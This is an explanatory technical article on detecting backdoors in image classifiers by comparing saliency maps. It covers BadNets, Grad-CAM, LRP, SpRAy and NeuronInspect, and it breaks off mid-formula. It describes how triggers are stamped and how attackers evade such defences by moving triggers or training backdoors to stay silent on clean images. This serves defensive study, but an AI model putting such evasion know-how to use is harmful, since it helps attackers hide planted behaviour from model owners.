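# Detecting backdoors in image classifiers by finding salient regions common to many inputs

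## How comparing saliency maps could reveal a backdoor

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "stop sign" or "ship". Most are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from labelled examples, so anyone who controls part of the training can plant a behaviour that the owner didn't ask for. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that makes the model return a label chosen by the attacker, called the target class, whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture. The model works normally on pictures without the trigger.

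One family of defences takes many images, maps which parts of each one mattered for the model's answer, and looks for a region that mattered in all of them. Such a region could reveal a backdoor because objects such as dogs, ships and road signs appear in different places from image to image, while an attacker may always put the trigger in the same place, such as the bottom right-hand corner.

### A sticker on a stop sign

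*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) provides the standard example. The researchers trained a traffic-sign detector on a public set of 8,612 American images, plus altered copies that showed a stop sign with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom and were labelled "speed limit". The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with this trigger as speed-limit signs. On clean images, which lack the trigger, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. The researchers then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

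That gap of 0.7 points is why the usual check fails. A buyer who tries the model on held-back pictures is trying it on clean images, where it works. (On speed-limit signs alone the loss was larger, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer with no honest model for comparison would have little reason to find the lower figure odd.)

The 90.3% is an attack success rate, the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni compute this rate only on images from the other classes in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), because images from the target class should get that label anyway.

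Stamping a trigger onto an image takes one line of arithmetic, here in the notation that Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) use in *NeuronInspect*:

x′ = x(1 − m) + pm

Here x is the clean image, p is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 wherever the trigger goes and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the formula keeps the original pixel where m is 0 and replaces it with the pattern's pixel where m is 1. A mask value in between, such as 0.1, makes the trigger translucent. If the attacker adds x′ to the training set, x′ is called a poisoned image.

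The mask m determines where the trigger goes, and the pattern determines what it looks like. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues made a classifier of handwritten digits respond to a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The pixel's position was the same in every picture, so m is identical for all images. The position of the sticker on the stop sign varies from picture to picture, because Gu and colleagues placed it relative to the sign's outline and scaled it to the sign's size. A search for a fixed region would therefore have trouble finding the sticker, which is the best-known trigger in the literature, unless someone first cropped every picture to the sign.

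### Three ways to draw a saliency map

A saliency map is a picture of how much each part of an image contributed to the model's score for a class. Many papers call it a heatmap. Methods for producing saliency maps differ in how contribution is defined.

The oldest of the three described here uses plain gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier so simple that its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There the importance of a pixel is just the size of its weight. A deep network is far from that simple, but close to any one image I₀ it behaves roughly as if it were:

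S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient of the class score S, and its entries measure how fast S changes when each pixel changes slightly. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry, and for a colour image it takes the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues use the raw class score rather than the final probability because the probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall.

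Gradient-based saliency maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out. They also measure how the score would change if a pixel changed, whereas a defender wants to know how much each pixel contributed to the score. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) stresses this distinction. A sticker could in principle determine the classification so firmly that small changes to the sticker would hardly affect the score, and its gradient would then be small.

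Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns the picture into stacks of smaller grids called feature maps, each of which records where some learned feature occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which still keep track of position but already respond to things like parts of objects. They compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aₖ, and average over the Z cells of each map. This leaves one weight per map, or "channel":

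αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Then they add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set every negative result to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where their values are 4 and 5, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the cell stays on the map. In a cell where their values are 1 and 5, the sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because they probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

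The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a widely used network, it has 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a 16 × 16 pixel square. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) reproduced the older attacks by stamping a 20 × 20 pixel trigger on such images, which is only slightly wider than one cell. The salient region is the set of pixels where the map exceeds a threshold, which Selvaraju and colleagues set at 15% of the map's maximum.

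Grad-CAM maps are less detailed than maps from pixel gradients, but they differ more between classes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM gives clearly different maps for "cat" and for "dog", whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found the maps from pixel gradients nearly identical across classes. A defender who does not know the target class has to check the classes one at a time, and so needs maps that differ between them.

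Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the model's output as a quantity to share out. It starts from the score f(x) and works backwards. Each neuron j hands its relevance Rⱼ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and the sum over h runs over all the neurons that feed j. If a neuron has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* makes conservation of relevance part of the method's definition, which means the relevances in every layer, down to the pixels, add up to the same total, f(x).

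Because of conservation, each pixel's value can be read as its share of the score, though *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) adds that the sum can differ from the score by the amount that the network's constant terms and a small stabilising term absorb. Conservation also does not guarantee that a method assigns relevance to the right pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical comparison of such methods, notes that certain rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

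### Five images on a small grid

Suppose a defender has five images that a backdoored model assigns to the target class, each with a trigger in the bottom right corner. The defender computes a saliency map for each image, applies a threshold and lays a 4 × 4 grid over the result. In each image, the salient region covers the trigger's cell and two cells of an ordinary object. Cells are written as (row, column).

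| Image | Salient cells on the object | Salient cell on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1), (1,2) | (4,4) |
| B | (2,2), (2,3) | (4,4) |
| C | (3,1), (3,2) | (4,4) |
| D | (1,3), (2,3) | (4,4) |
| E | (2,1), (3,1) | (4,4) |

Counting how many images make each cell salient gives this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
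| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The trigger's cell, (4,4), scores 5, and no other cell scores more than 2. Cell (4,4) is a common salient region, meaning that the same image coordinates are salient in many different images. If three of the sixteen cells in each image were salient at random, a given cell would be salient in all five images with probability (3/16)⁵, or about 0.0002, and the probability that any cell would be is about 0.4%. With more images, the probability is even lower. Salient regions in real photographs are not randomly placed, though, so a common region can be more likely than this calculation suggests, even without a backdoor.

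### Four assumptions

A defender who concludes that a model has a backdoor because one cell stands out is assuming that the trigger dominates the model's decision, that the saliency map shows what dominates it, that the trigger appears in the same place in every image, and that the positions of ordinary salient objects vary between images.

The safest of these assumptions is that the trigger dominates, because an attack is unlikely to work well if its trigger is weak. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) starts from the idea that a pattern that works on many different pictures must overpower whatever else is in them. *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on attacking object detectors, gives the same reason for the popularity of saliency maps in the search for triggers. But the trigger may dominate only partly. A 90% success rate measures how often the model outputs the target label, not whether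 the trigger alone produced it. If the model relies on both the trigger and the scenery, the scenery takes part of the saliency, and the trigger may fall below the threshold in some images. If that happened in two of the five images above, the corner's score would fall from 5 to 3, while ordinary cells score 2. The corner would still score higher, but the difference would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

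It is more doubtful whether the map shows what dominates the model's prediction. According to Li and colleagues, it does so only if the trigger is compact and big enough to register. Even then, the map may include too much. In an example from Chou and colleagues, the Grad-CAM region for a face-recognition model covered both the trigger and the person's face. The result also depends on the threshold. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM with a fixed threshold does not always capture the whole object that influenced the model. Its method keeps the parts of the map with a weight above 0.7, and uses them only to narrow down a later search. Selvaraju and colleagues use a much lower cut-off of 15%, so two defenders with the same map could get quite different regions. If the map is wrong, the defender either misses the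 trigger or settles on a region that had little to do with the prediction.

Of the comparison's assumptions, the attacker has the most control over whether the trigger stays in the same place. If the trigger moves to cells (4,4), (1,4), (4,1), (3,3) and (4,2) in the five images, each of those cells scores 1. The highest count on the grid is then 2, and it comes from ordinary objects. The backdoor may work as well as before, but the comparison no longer reveals it.

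Attackers have some reason to keep a trigger in the same place. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that a backdoor trained with a static trigger may not activate if the trigger differs from the one used in training, for example in its position. An attacker who trained with the trigger in one corner may therefore have to keep it there. But attackers can also vary the trigger's position during training, and a sticker on a real object will appear in different parts of the image depending on the camera angle. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. An attacker who plans to use a physical trigger therefore has good reason to train the backdoor to work when the trigger moves.

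If any of these three assumptions fails, the defender misses a backdoor. Finding no common region is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

The remaining assumption is that ordinary salient objects do not appear in the same place across images. When they do, the defender may get a false alarm. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged heatmaps over pictures of ships, the average peaked at the centre of the image, even though there had been no attack. The individual maps differed a good deal, with the wheelhouse important in one and the sails or the bow in another. The problem is likely to be worse with faces, because many people who work with them, including Li and colleagues, align and centre them before training, which brings the eyes to roughly the same pixels in every picture. A defender can correct for some of this by comparing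 classes, since a centre that is salient for every class is less suspicious than a corner that is salient for only one.

A salient region shared by many inputs, such as one corner, is evidence that the model relies on a fixed spot in the image, but it does not prove an attack. A photographer's watermark on many pictures of one class could produce the same pattern, so someone still has to look at what is in that spot.

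### Same position and same effect

A salient region can be "common to many images" in two senses, which papers do not always distinguish. It can have the same position in every image, which a defender checks by overlaying the saliency maps and counting how many highlight each position. It can also have the same effect on every image, which a defender checks by cutting the region out of one image, pasting it onto others and seeing whether the model's prediction changes.

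A salient region can be common to many inputs because it appears in the same position in each, or because its content has the same effect on each. A fixed-position trigger is common in the first sense. A reusable trigger, one pattern that works on many different images wherever it is placed, is common in the second. Many triggers are both, such as a white square that always appears in the corner but would also work elsewhere. The yellow sticker used by Gu and colleagues has the same effect on different signs but no fixed position. An attacker could also confine the trigger to one corner but vary its pattern from image to image, which makes it a sample-specific trigger. The saliency maps would then all highlight the corner, but a patch copied from one image might have no effect on another. Some static triggers work only in their own corner. Such a trigger passes the pasting test if the defender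 pastes it at the same coordinates, but may fail anywhere else.

The word "universal" has caused some of the mixing. For Chou and colleagues a universal attack is one whose malicious object the attacker makes once and reuses on many inputs, which is about effect. Li and colleagues describe saliency defences in general as "finding universal saliency regions across different images", which sounds like counting positions, though the main defence they have in mind is SentiNet, and SentiNet pastes. They conclude that such defences need the same trigger in every image. For pasting that is right. For counting, the trigger only has to be in the same place, whatever it looks like. (Their own attack gives neither test much to hold on to, because it spreads a different faint noise over the whole of each image.)

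### What the defender has to work with

The number of trigger-carrying images a defender can compare depends on what the defender examines. Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they examine the model, the training dataset or the data coming in during use, and saliency methods exist for all three. These methods all need access to the model's internals to compute gradients and relevances, so a customer who can only send images to someone else's server and receive labels cannot produce the maps.

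In the first case, the defender has a suspect model and a supply of clean images, like anyone who has downloaded a finished model. None of these images contains the trigger. *Rethinking interpretation* (2023) argues that the saliency map of a particular image cannot expose a backdoor if nobody knows whether a trigger is present. Huang and colleagues assume that clean images can be enough. They draw maps for every class on the same clean images and look for a class whose map stays much the same across the images. The defender must then assume both that the trigger dominates when it is present and that the region where it would go influences the target class's score even when the trigger is absent.

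A defender who holds a suspect training set is better off, because it contains the poisoned images. In the usual attack, all of them carry the target label, so the defender should compare maps within each class rather than across the whole set. Li and colleagues, for example, poisoned 10% of a training set of 100,000 images, which had 200 classes of 500 images each. That puts about 10,000 stamped images under the target label with at most 500 genuine ones, and a trigger in a fixed place would show up in nearly every map of that class. But Guo and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that succeeded more than 90% of the time after poisoning roughly one training image in 10,000. With so few poisoned images, simply counting how often each region is salient would not make the trigger stand out from the ordinary images, and the defender would first have to separate the maps into groups.

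The last defender watches live inputs as they reach a model in use. The trigger may appear in only one picture. A defender can use that picture to see which patch led to the model's answer and try the patch on other images, but finding a common region would require storing inputs and waiting for the attacker to come back. Time may also be short, since a filter in front of a self-driving car's camera cannot delay the car. Huang and colleagues object to this approach because, by the time a triggered picture arrives, it is too late to discover the backdoor. That seems too strong where a filter can reject the picture before anything acts on the label, but it explains why they took on the harder task of working from clean images alone.

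## Clustering heatmaps to find a source tag in horse photographs

In one well-documented case, a classifier learned by accident to rely on a salient region common to many inputs. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, because they come from the same horse-themed website. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that one classifier was using this tag to recognise horses.

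### The tag and the sports car

The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design than a deep neural network. It describes many small patches of a picture, summarises the descriptions statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. It makes a separate summary for each of eight areas: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. The model can therefore learn that a pattern in the bottom left quarter means "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues think this is one reason it learned to use the tag.

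The Fisher vector model's test scores did not reveal that it relied on the tag. Its average precision on horses, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the pictures of a class above all others, was 80.5 out of 100, close to a deep neural network's 81.6. But in heatmaps for the same picture, the network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was on the lower left corner, where the tag was.

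Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in that corner disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the neural network's prediction. Each of these tests used a single picture, so they don't give a rate to compare with the 90.3% for the sticker on the stop sign. In a broader comparison, too, the Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger share of the horse pictures with a tag than of those without one, while the tag made little difference to the network.

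The tag works much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. It is a small pattern, unrelated to the object, that pushes the model towards one class. A learning algorithm has no information about why a pattern goes with a label, so a website's tag on horse pictures and an attacker's sticker on mislabelled stop signs both offer an easy way to fit the data.

The tag probably influences the model less than a planted trigger would. It appears on pictures of horses, so the model could often have classified them correctly without it, whereas the sticker had to override the features of the stop sign. The tag is also easier for a defender to find because, unlike a planted trigger, it appears in the ordinary test pictures.

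### How SpRAy groups the maps

Averaging all the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps is enough to reveal the tag. Relevance in that average collects along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, while in the network's average it is concentrated around the centre. Averaging works less well when a pattern appears in a smaller share of the images, because the other maps dilute it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore propose Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the maps before anyone looks at them.

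SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every image in a class. Each map divides the class score among the image's pixels. Because the photographs differ in size and shape, Lapuschkin and colleagues converted the maps to a common format by laying a 20 × 20 grid over each one and adding up the relevance in each cell. They got much the same results with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50.

The method then compares every pair of maps, cell by cell. The squared distance between maps a and b is

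d² = Σₚ (aₚ − bₚ)²

where p runs over the 400 cells. Two maps count as neighbours if either one is among the k maps closest to the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 6 for a class of 300. This gives a table W with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair.

The next step turns W into a graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

Here D is the matrix with each map's number of neighbours on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of L, the numbers λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Lv = λv, show how the maps are linked. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of groups that have no links to each other.

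Take four maps, where 1 and 2 are neighbours and so are 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have some links between them. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joined maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one of them is exactly zero now, but there is still a large jump after the second, and this jump, or eigengap, suggests two groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of images.)

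An ordinary clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to assign each map to a group. Finally, a person looks at pictures and heatmaps from each group and decides whether the model bases its answers on relevant features. SpRAy cannot make this judgment, because a tight group of maps may just as well show a legitimate feature of the object.

### Hurdles, tags and blue borders

For horses, the eigenvalues of the Fisher vector model's maps jump after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group of pictures, and on wooden hurdles and other things found at riding events in another. The other two groups showed the tag, one in portrait and one in landscape pictures.

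When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, they got one connected mass, sorted by scene and colour, and the tag was too small to stand out. The neural network's heatmaps also formed a single mass. So the groups came from how the Fisher vector model used the pictures.

The neural network relied on a different artefact, an accidental pattern in the data that goes with a label. The network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the missing strips by copying the edge pixels, and cut out the central 227 × 227 pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this left smooth blue bands at the top and bottom, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and noticed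 it only when SpRAy put a small set of aeroplane heatmaps with strong relevance at the borders in a separate group.

They checked the finding by filling the strips in other ways. For aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and uniform sky blue lowered it less than random colours did. For pictures without an aeroplane, strips of a suitable uniform colour raised the score. The effect was larger in the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which have strips at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which have them at the sides.

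This is good evidence that the bands affect the network's output, but the network relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the bands are less like a backdoor trigger than the horse tag is. SpRAy can group the bands easily because the padding puts them in nearly the same place in every landscape picture of the same shape.

### Why one tag became two groups

The horse tag is a single pattern, and the model presumably used it in the same way in portrait and landscape pictures. SpRAy probably split it into two groups because of the resizing, though Lapuschkin and colleagues do not explain the split.

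The Fisher vector model works on pictures of at most 480 pixels on a side. Suppose that a landscape picture measures 480 × 320 pixels, a portrait picture measures 320 × 480, and each has a tag 96 pixels wide and 16 high in the bottom left corner. On a 20 × 20 grid, a cell of the landscape picture is 24 pixels wide and 16 high, so the tag fills four cells of the bottom row. A cell of the portrait picture is 16 wide and 24 high, and the tag stretches over six. If each tag has a total relevance of 1, spread evenly, the squared distance between the two maps is

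4 × (1/4 − 1/6)² + 2 × (1/6)² = 1/12

or about 0.08, whereas two landscape tags are at distance 0. The difference is small, but SpRAy links each map only to its few nearest neighbours. If there are enough tags of each orientation, landscape tags will link to landscape tags and portrait tags to portrait tags. Padding the maps to squares before laying the grid would separate the tags further. The landscape tag would end up above a strip of padding and the portrait tag to the right of one, and they would have no cell in common.

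Other explanations are possible, such as the website placing its tag differently on portrait pictures. But that would be a difference in position too.

The weakness lies in the distance, which compares each cell only with the same cell in the other map. Suppose that each of two maps has a weight of 1 in one pixel and 0 everywhere else. If the two pixels coincide, the squared distance is 0. If they do not, it is

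(1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2

and it makes no difference whether the pixels are next to each other or in opposite corners. In real heatmaps relevance covers an area, so the distance rises gradually as two areas move apart. Once they no longer overlap, it stops rising. A coarse grid helps a little, because it ignores movements within a cell.

A trigger that moves may therefore not form a group at all. Suppose that an ordinary object spreads a total relevance of 1 evenly over 50 cells. The squared distance between its map and one with all its relevance in a single cell outside those 50 is 1 + 50 × (1/50)² = 1.02. Two concentrated maps with the trigger in different cells have a squared distance of 2. Each is closer to the ordinary object's map than to the other, so SpRAy would tend to link poisoned images to clean ones. If the attacker poisoned 1,000 images using only ten positions, SpRAy might still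 find ten groups of about 100, and a person could notice the same sticker in each. With hundreds of positions, each position would have only a few images, which would leave little for SpRAy to find.

### A ranking for a thousand classes

A person can read the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but ImageNet, another standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) so extended SpRAy in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* to rank the classes automatically. They cluster each class's maps several times, with a different number of clusters each time, and compare the distance between clusters with the spread within them. They average the results to get the class's separability score, and a person inspects the highest-scoring classes first.

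Many of the artefacts they found this way were watermarks. Pictures of garbage trucks had one in the bottom left corner, and pictures of cartons had Chinese characters across the centre and a second watermark at the bottom right. In the class "stole", a group of maps highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. That group was less clearly separated from the rest, perhaps because heads vary more in position and appearance than watermarks do.

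To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to whether a class had an artefact, but it was nearly useless for the rest. Even some of the lowest-scoring classes had one, so a low score does not rule out an artefact.

Anders and colleagues also planted their own artefact in a set of handwritten digits. They coloured 20% of the examples of one digit, trained a model, and repeated this for all ten digits. The score was clearly higher for six of them. For 2 and 4, the model had barely learned the colour, so there was little to detect. The method missed the artefact for 8, where the score was near zero even though the model often took coloured digits for 8s. This test kept the relevance of each colour channel separate. If the channels had been added together,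 as people often do when drawing heatmaps, the heatmap of a coloured digit might have looked much like that of a white one.

Their experiment with a true backdoor used a detector that does not rely on saliency maps. They put a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of small pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. To imitate an accident, they added the patch to 25% of the airplane pictures and left the labels unchanged. To plant a backdoor, they added it to 10% of all training pictures and changed their labels to "airplane". They then searched for the patched pictures with Spectral Signatures, a method that looks for outliers in the network's internal activations.

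Spectral Signatures separated backdoored pictures from unpatched ones perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patched picture gets a higher outlier score than an unpatched one. For the accidental patch it was about 0.5, or chance level. Anders and colleagues explain that an accidental artefact always appears beside genuine features of its class, while a backdoored picture looks unlike the rest of its class. The number of patched pictures may also explain part of the gap. In the backdoor case, about 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures were patched and labelled as aeroplanes, compared with only 1,250 in the accidental case. The result suggests that planted backdoors are easier to find than accidental artefacts, but it does not test SpRAy.

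Anders and colleagues also tried clustering relevance from the network's inner layers. Deeper layers respond less to the details of a picture, so clustering there might group artefacts whose pixels differ. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the groups were clearest at the input. The most distinct mountain bike group had a grey border and a watermark. For "swimming trunks", the groups were clearest at an intermediate layer, where one consisted of bare male upper bodies. Inner layers can therefore help find artefacts that vary in appearance.

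None of these three classes shows what happens when the same patch moves. Using inner layers alone probably would not handle this, because a patch that moves in the picture also moves in a convolutional layer's feature maps. A defender could add up each feature's relevance over all positions to get one number per feature. Patches in different corners should then produce similar numbers, as long as the network responds to them with the same features. A later method, Heatmap Clustering, instead compares maps with a distance that ignores position.

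### An independent test in 2026

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They trained networks on five sets of images in which an irrelevant feature was correlated with the class, and used SpRAy to identify which images had the feature. For most of the sets they used 1,000 images, and the smallest groups had only 10.

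SpRAy did very well on Squares, a set of artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background, where the brightness of the background gave away the class. In one version, only 3 of the 1,000 labels were wrong. It did much worse on photographs. One set consisted of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark in the bottom right corner, which was usually bold for smiling faces and faint for the others. Ten of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to flag 30 of the 500, and 6 of these had the bold watermark. The other 24 were false alarms, which gives a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of about 5%.

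The watermark was always in the same corner, so a change in position cannot explain this failure. Delzer and Bender suspect that ten pictures were too few and too varied to form a group. They also point out that every face had a watermark and only its opacity differed. A trigger that is either present or absent should be easier to find, but an attacker may also poison very few images.

In other cases, SpRAy grouped images by a feature other than the one sought. Delzer and Bender wanted to separate photographs of blond and non-blond people by gender, but the maps tended to group by background colour and gave no usable labels. In a set of microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, a few images with a black bar across them made the difference in colour between the hospitals' images less noticeable. A black bar that appears in only one class would be worth finding in a search for backdoors.

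The method also needed a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. The choice of layer mattered more than any other setting. They found by trial and error that an intermediate layer worked best for Squares and a layer near the output worked best for most of the other sets. Unlike a defender searching for an unknown trigger, they knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would get the same results.

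## NeuronInspect and the region that stays salient on clean images

SpRAy can find a pattern only if some of the images contain it. Huang and colleagues designed NeuronInspect for defenders who have only clean images. It draws a saliency map of each image for every class, including classes the image does not belong to. According to *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), the method assumes that the backdoored class's maps are similar across all samples. If a traffic-sign model's map for "speed limit" highlights the bottom right corner on stop signs, yield signs and roundabout signs alike, the corner probably has little to do with the signs.

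### Why a backdoor might show without its trigger

NeuronInspect may be able to locate a trigger using clean images because gradients measure how sensitive a class's score is to changes in the image. In a backdoored model, the target class's score would rise sharply if the pixels in the corner began to look like the trigger.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, call this a shortcut. In a clean model, turning every picture of other signs into a "speed limit" takes a large change. In a backdoored model, the change never has to be larger than the trigger:

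δ ≤ |T|

Here δ is the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to the target class, and |T| is the size of the trigger. The shortcut starts from clean images, so in principle clean images are enough to find it.

A nearby shortcut does not guarantee a visible gradient, however. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of a backdoored model as

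y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x))

where f is the ordinary classifier, g is the output that the backdoor wants, and h is a trigger recogniser that runs from 0 (no trigger) to 1 (trigger present). By the product rule, the backdoor's part of the gradient is

∂(gh)/∂x = h · ∂g/∂x + g · ∂h/∂x

On a clean image h should be close to 0. Tang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor shows anyway because ∂g/∂x is so large that even a small h leaves something to see. The other term can expose it too. Suppose that the backdoor adds 10h to the target class's score, and that h depends on the brightness b of the corner:

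h = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(b − 0.8)))

On a clean image with b = 0.3, h is 0.0067 and the backdoor adds only 0.07 to the score, too little to affect the label. But the score rises at a rate of 0.66 per unit of brightness, which a gradient map could show. If the recogniser were four times as steep, with 40 in place of 10, the rate would be less than a millionth, although the backdoor would work just as well on a bright trigger.

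NeuronInspect therefore depends on the model having learned its trigger somewhat imprecisely, so that the backdoor also responds to clean images. Tang and colleagues demonstrated that an attacker can hide a backdoor from gradient-based checks by training it not to respond to clean images.

There is also some evidence that clean images contain only part of the signal. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, drew Grad-CAM maps for 100 pictures with and without a trigger. For the target class, the two maps differed by 8.52% on average in a backdoored model and by 0.12% in a clean one. Adding the trigger changed the map a good deal, so whatever the clean picture's map revealed about the backdoor, it was not the whole picture. (Grad-CAM and pixel gradients can behave differently, so this is only indirect evidence about NeuronInspect.)

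### Rectified gradients and three features

NeuronInspect computes a gradient map of the raw class score, as Simonyan and colleagues did, except that it sets negative gradients to zero during backpropagation. This keeps only what raises the class score. Huang and colleagues call the result "rectified saliency".

NeuronInspect does not discuss a drawback of clipping negative gradients. If a trigger works by darkening pixels, the score rises as those pixels get darker, so their gradients are negative. Clipping may therefore remove part of the evidence for a black sticker while keeping the evidence for a white one.

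From the maps M of each class, NeuronInspect computes three numbers. All three should be low for the target class.

Sparseness is the sum of the map's absolute values:

f_sparse = Σᵢ Σⱼ |M(i, j)|

The target class's map should highlight the trigger's spot and little else. However, the formula measures total saliency, not how widely it spreads, so one pixel with a value of 10 scores the same as ten pixels with a value of 1. The idea is also in some tension with the explanation from Tang and colleagues, who expect an unusually large gradient at the trigger's spot, which would raise the sum. The formula doesn't scale the maps. If each map were first scaled to the same maximum, the two ideas would be compatible, because a high peak at the trigger's spot would reduce the values everywhere else.

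Smoothness is the sum of the absolute values that remain after a Laplacian filter:

f_smooth = Σᵢ Σⱼ |∇²M(i, j)|

The usual version of the filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. It gives zero in flat areas and large values at edges and isolated dots. The absolute outputs sum to 32 for four separate pixels with a value of 1, but to 16 for the same pixels in a 2 × 2 block. So this feature favours compact patches, such as a sticker, over scattered noise.

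Persistence is the feature that compares images. NeuronInspect applies a threshold T to each map, which leaves a 1 for every salient pixel and a 0 for every other, and combines the k results with XOR, or "exclusive or":

f_persistent = ‖T(M₁) ⊕ T(M₂) ⊕ … ⊕ T(Mₖ)‖₁

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The bars mean the number of 1s left at the end.

### What the XOR really counts

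For two maps, the formula works as intended and counts the pixels on which they disagree, so identical maps score 0. With more maps, the chain of XORs measures parity rather than agreement. A pixel ends up as 1 if it was salient in an odd number of maps, and as 0 otherwise.

Suppose A and B are non-overlapping regions of four pixels each. Four maps that highlight A, A, B and B score 0, which counts as perfectly persistent, although no region is common to all four. Three identical maps that highlight A score 4, because every pixel of A is salient three times, an odd number. So when the number of images is odd, a trigger region that appears in every map makes the class look less persistent.

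Adding images doesn't help. If a pixel is salient in each map independently with probability p, the chance that it ends up as 1 is

(1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ) / 2

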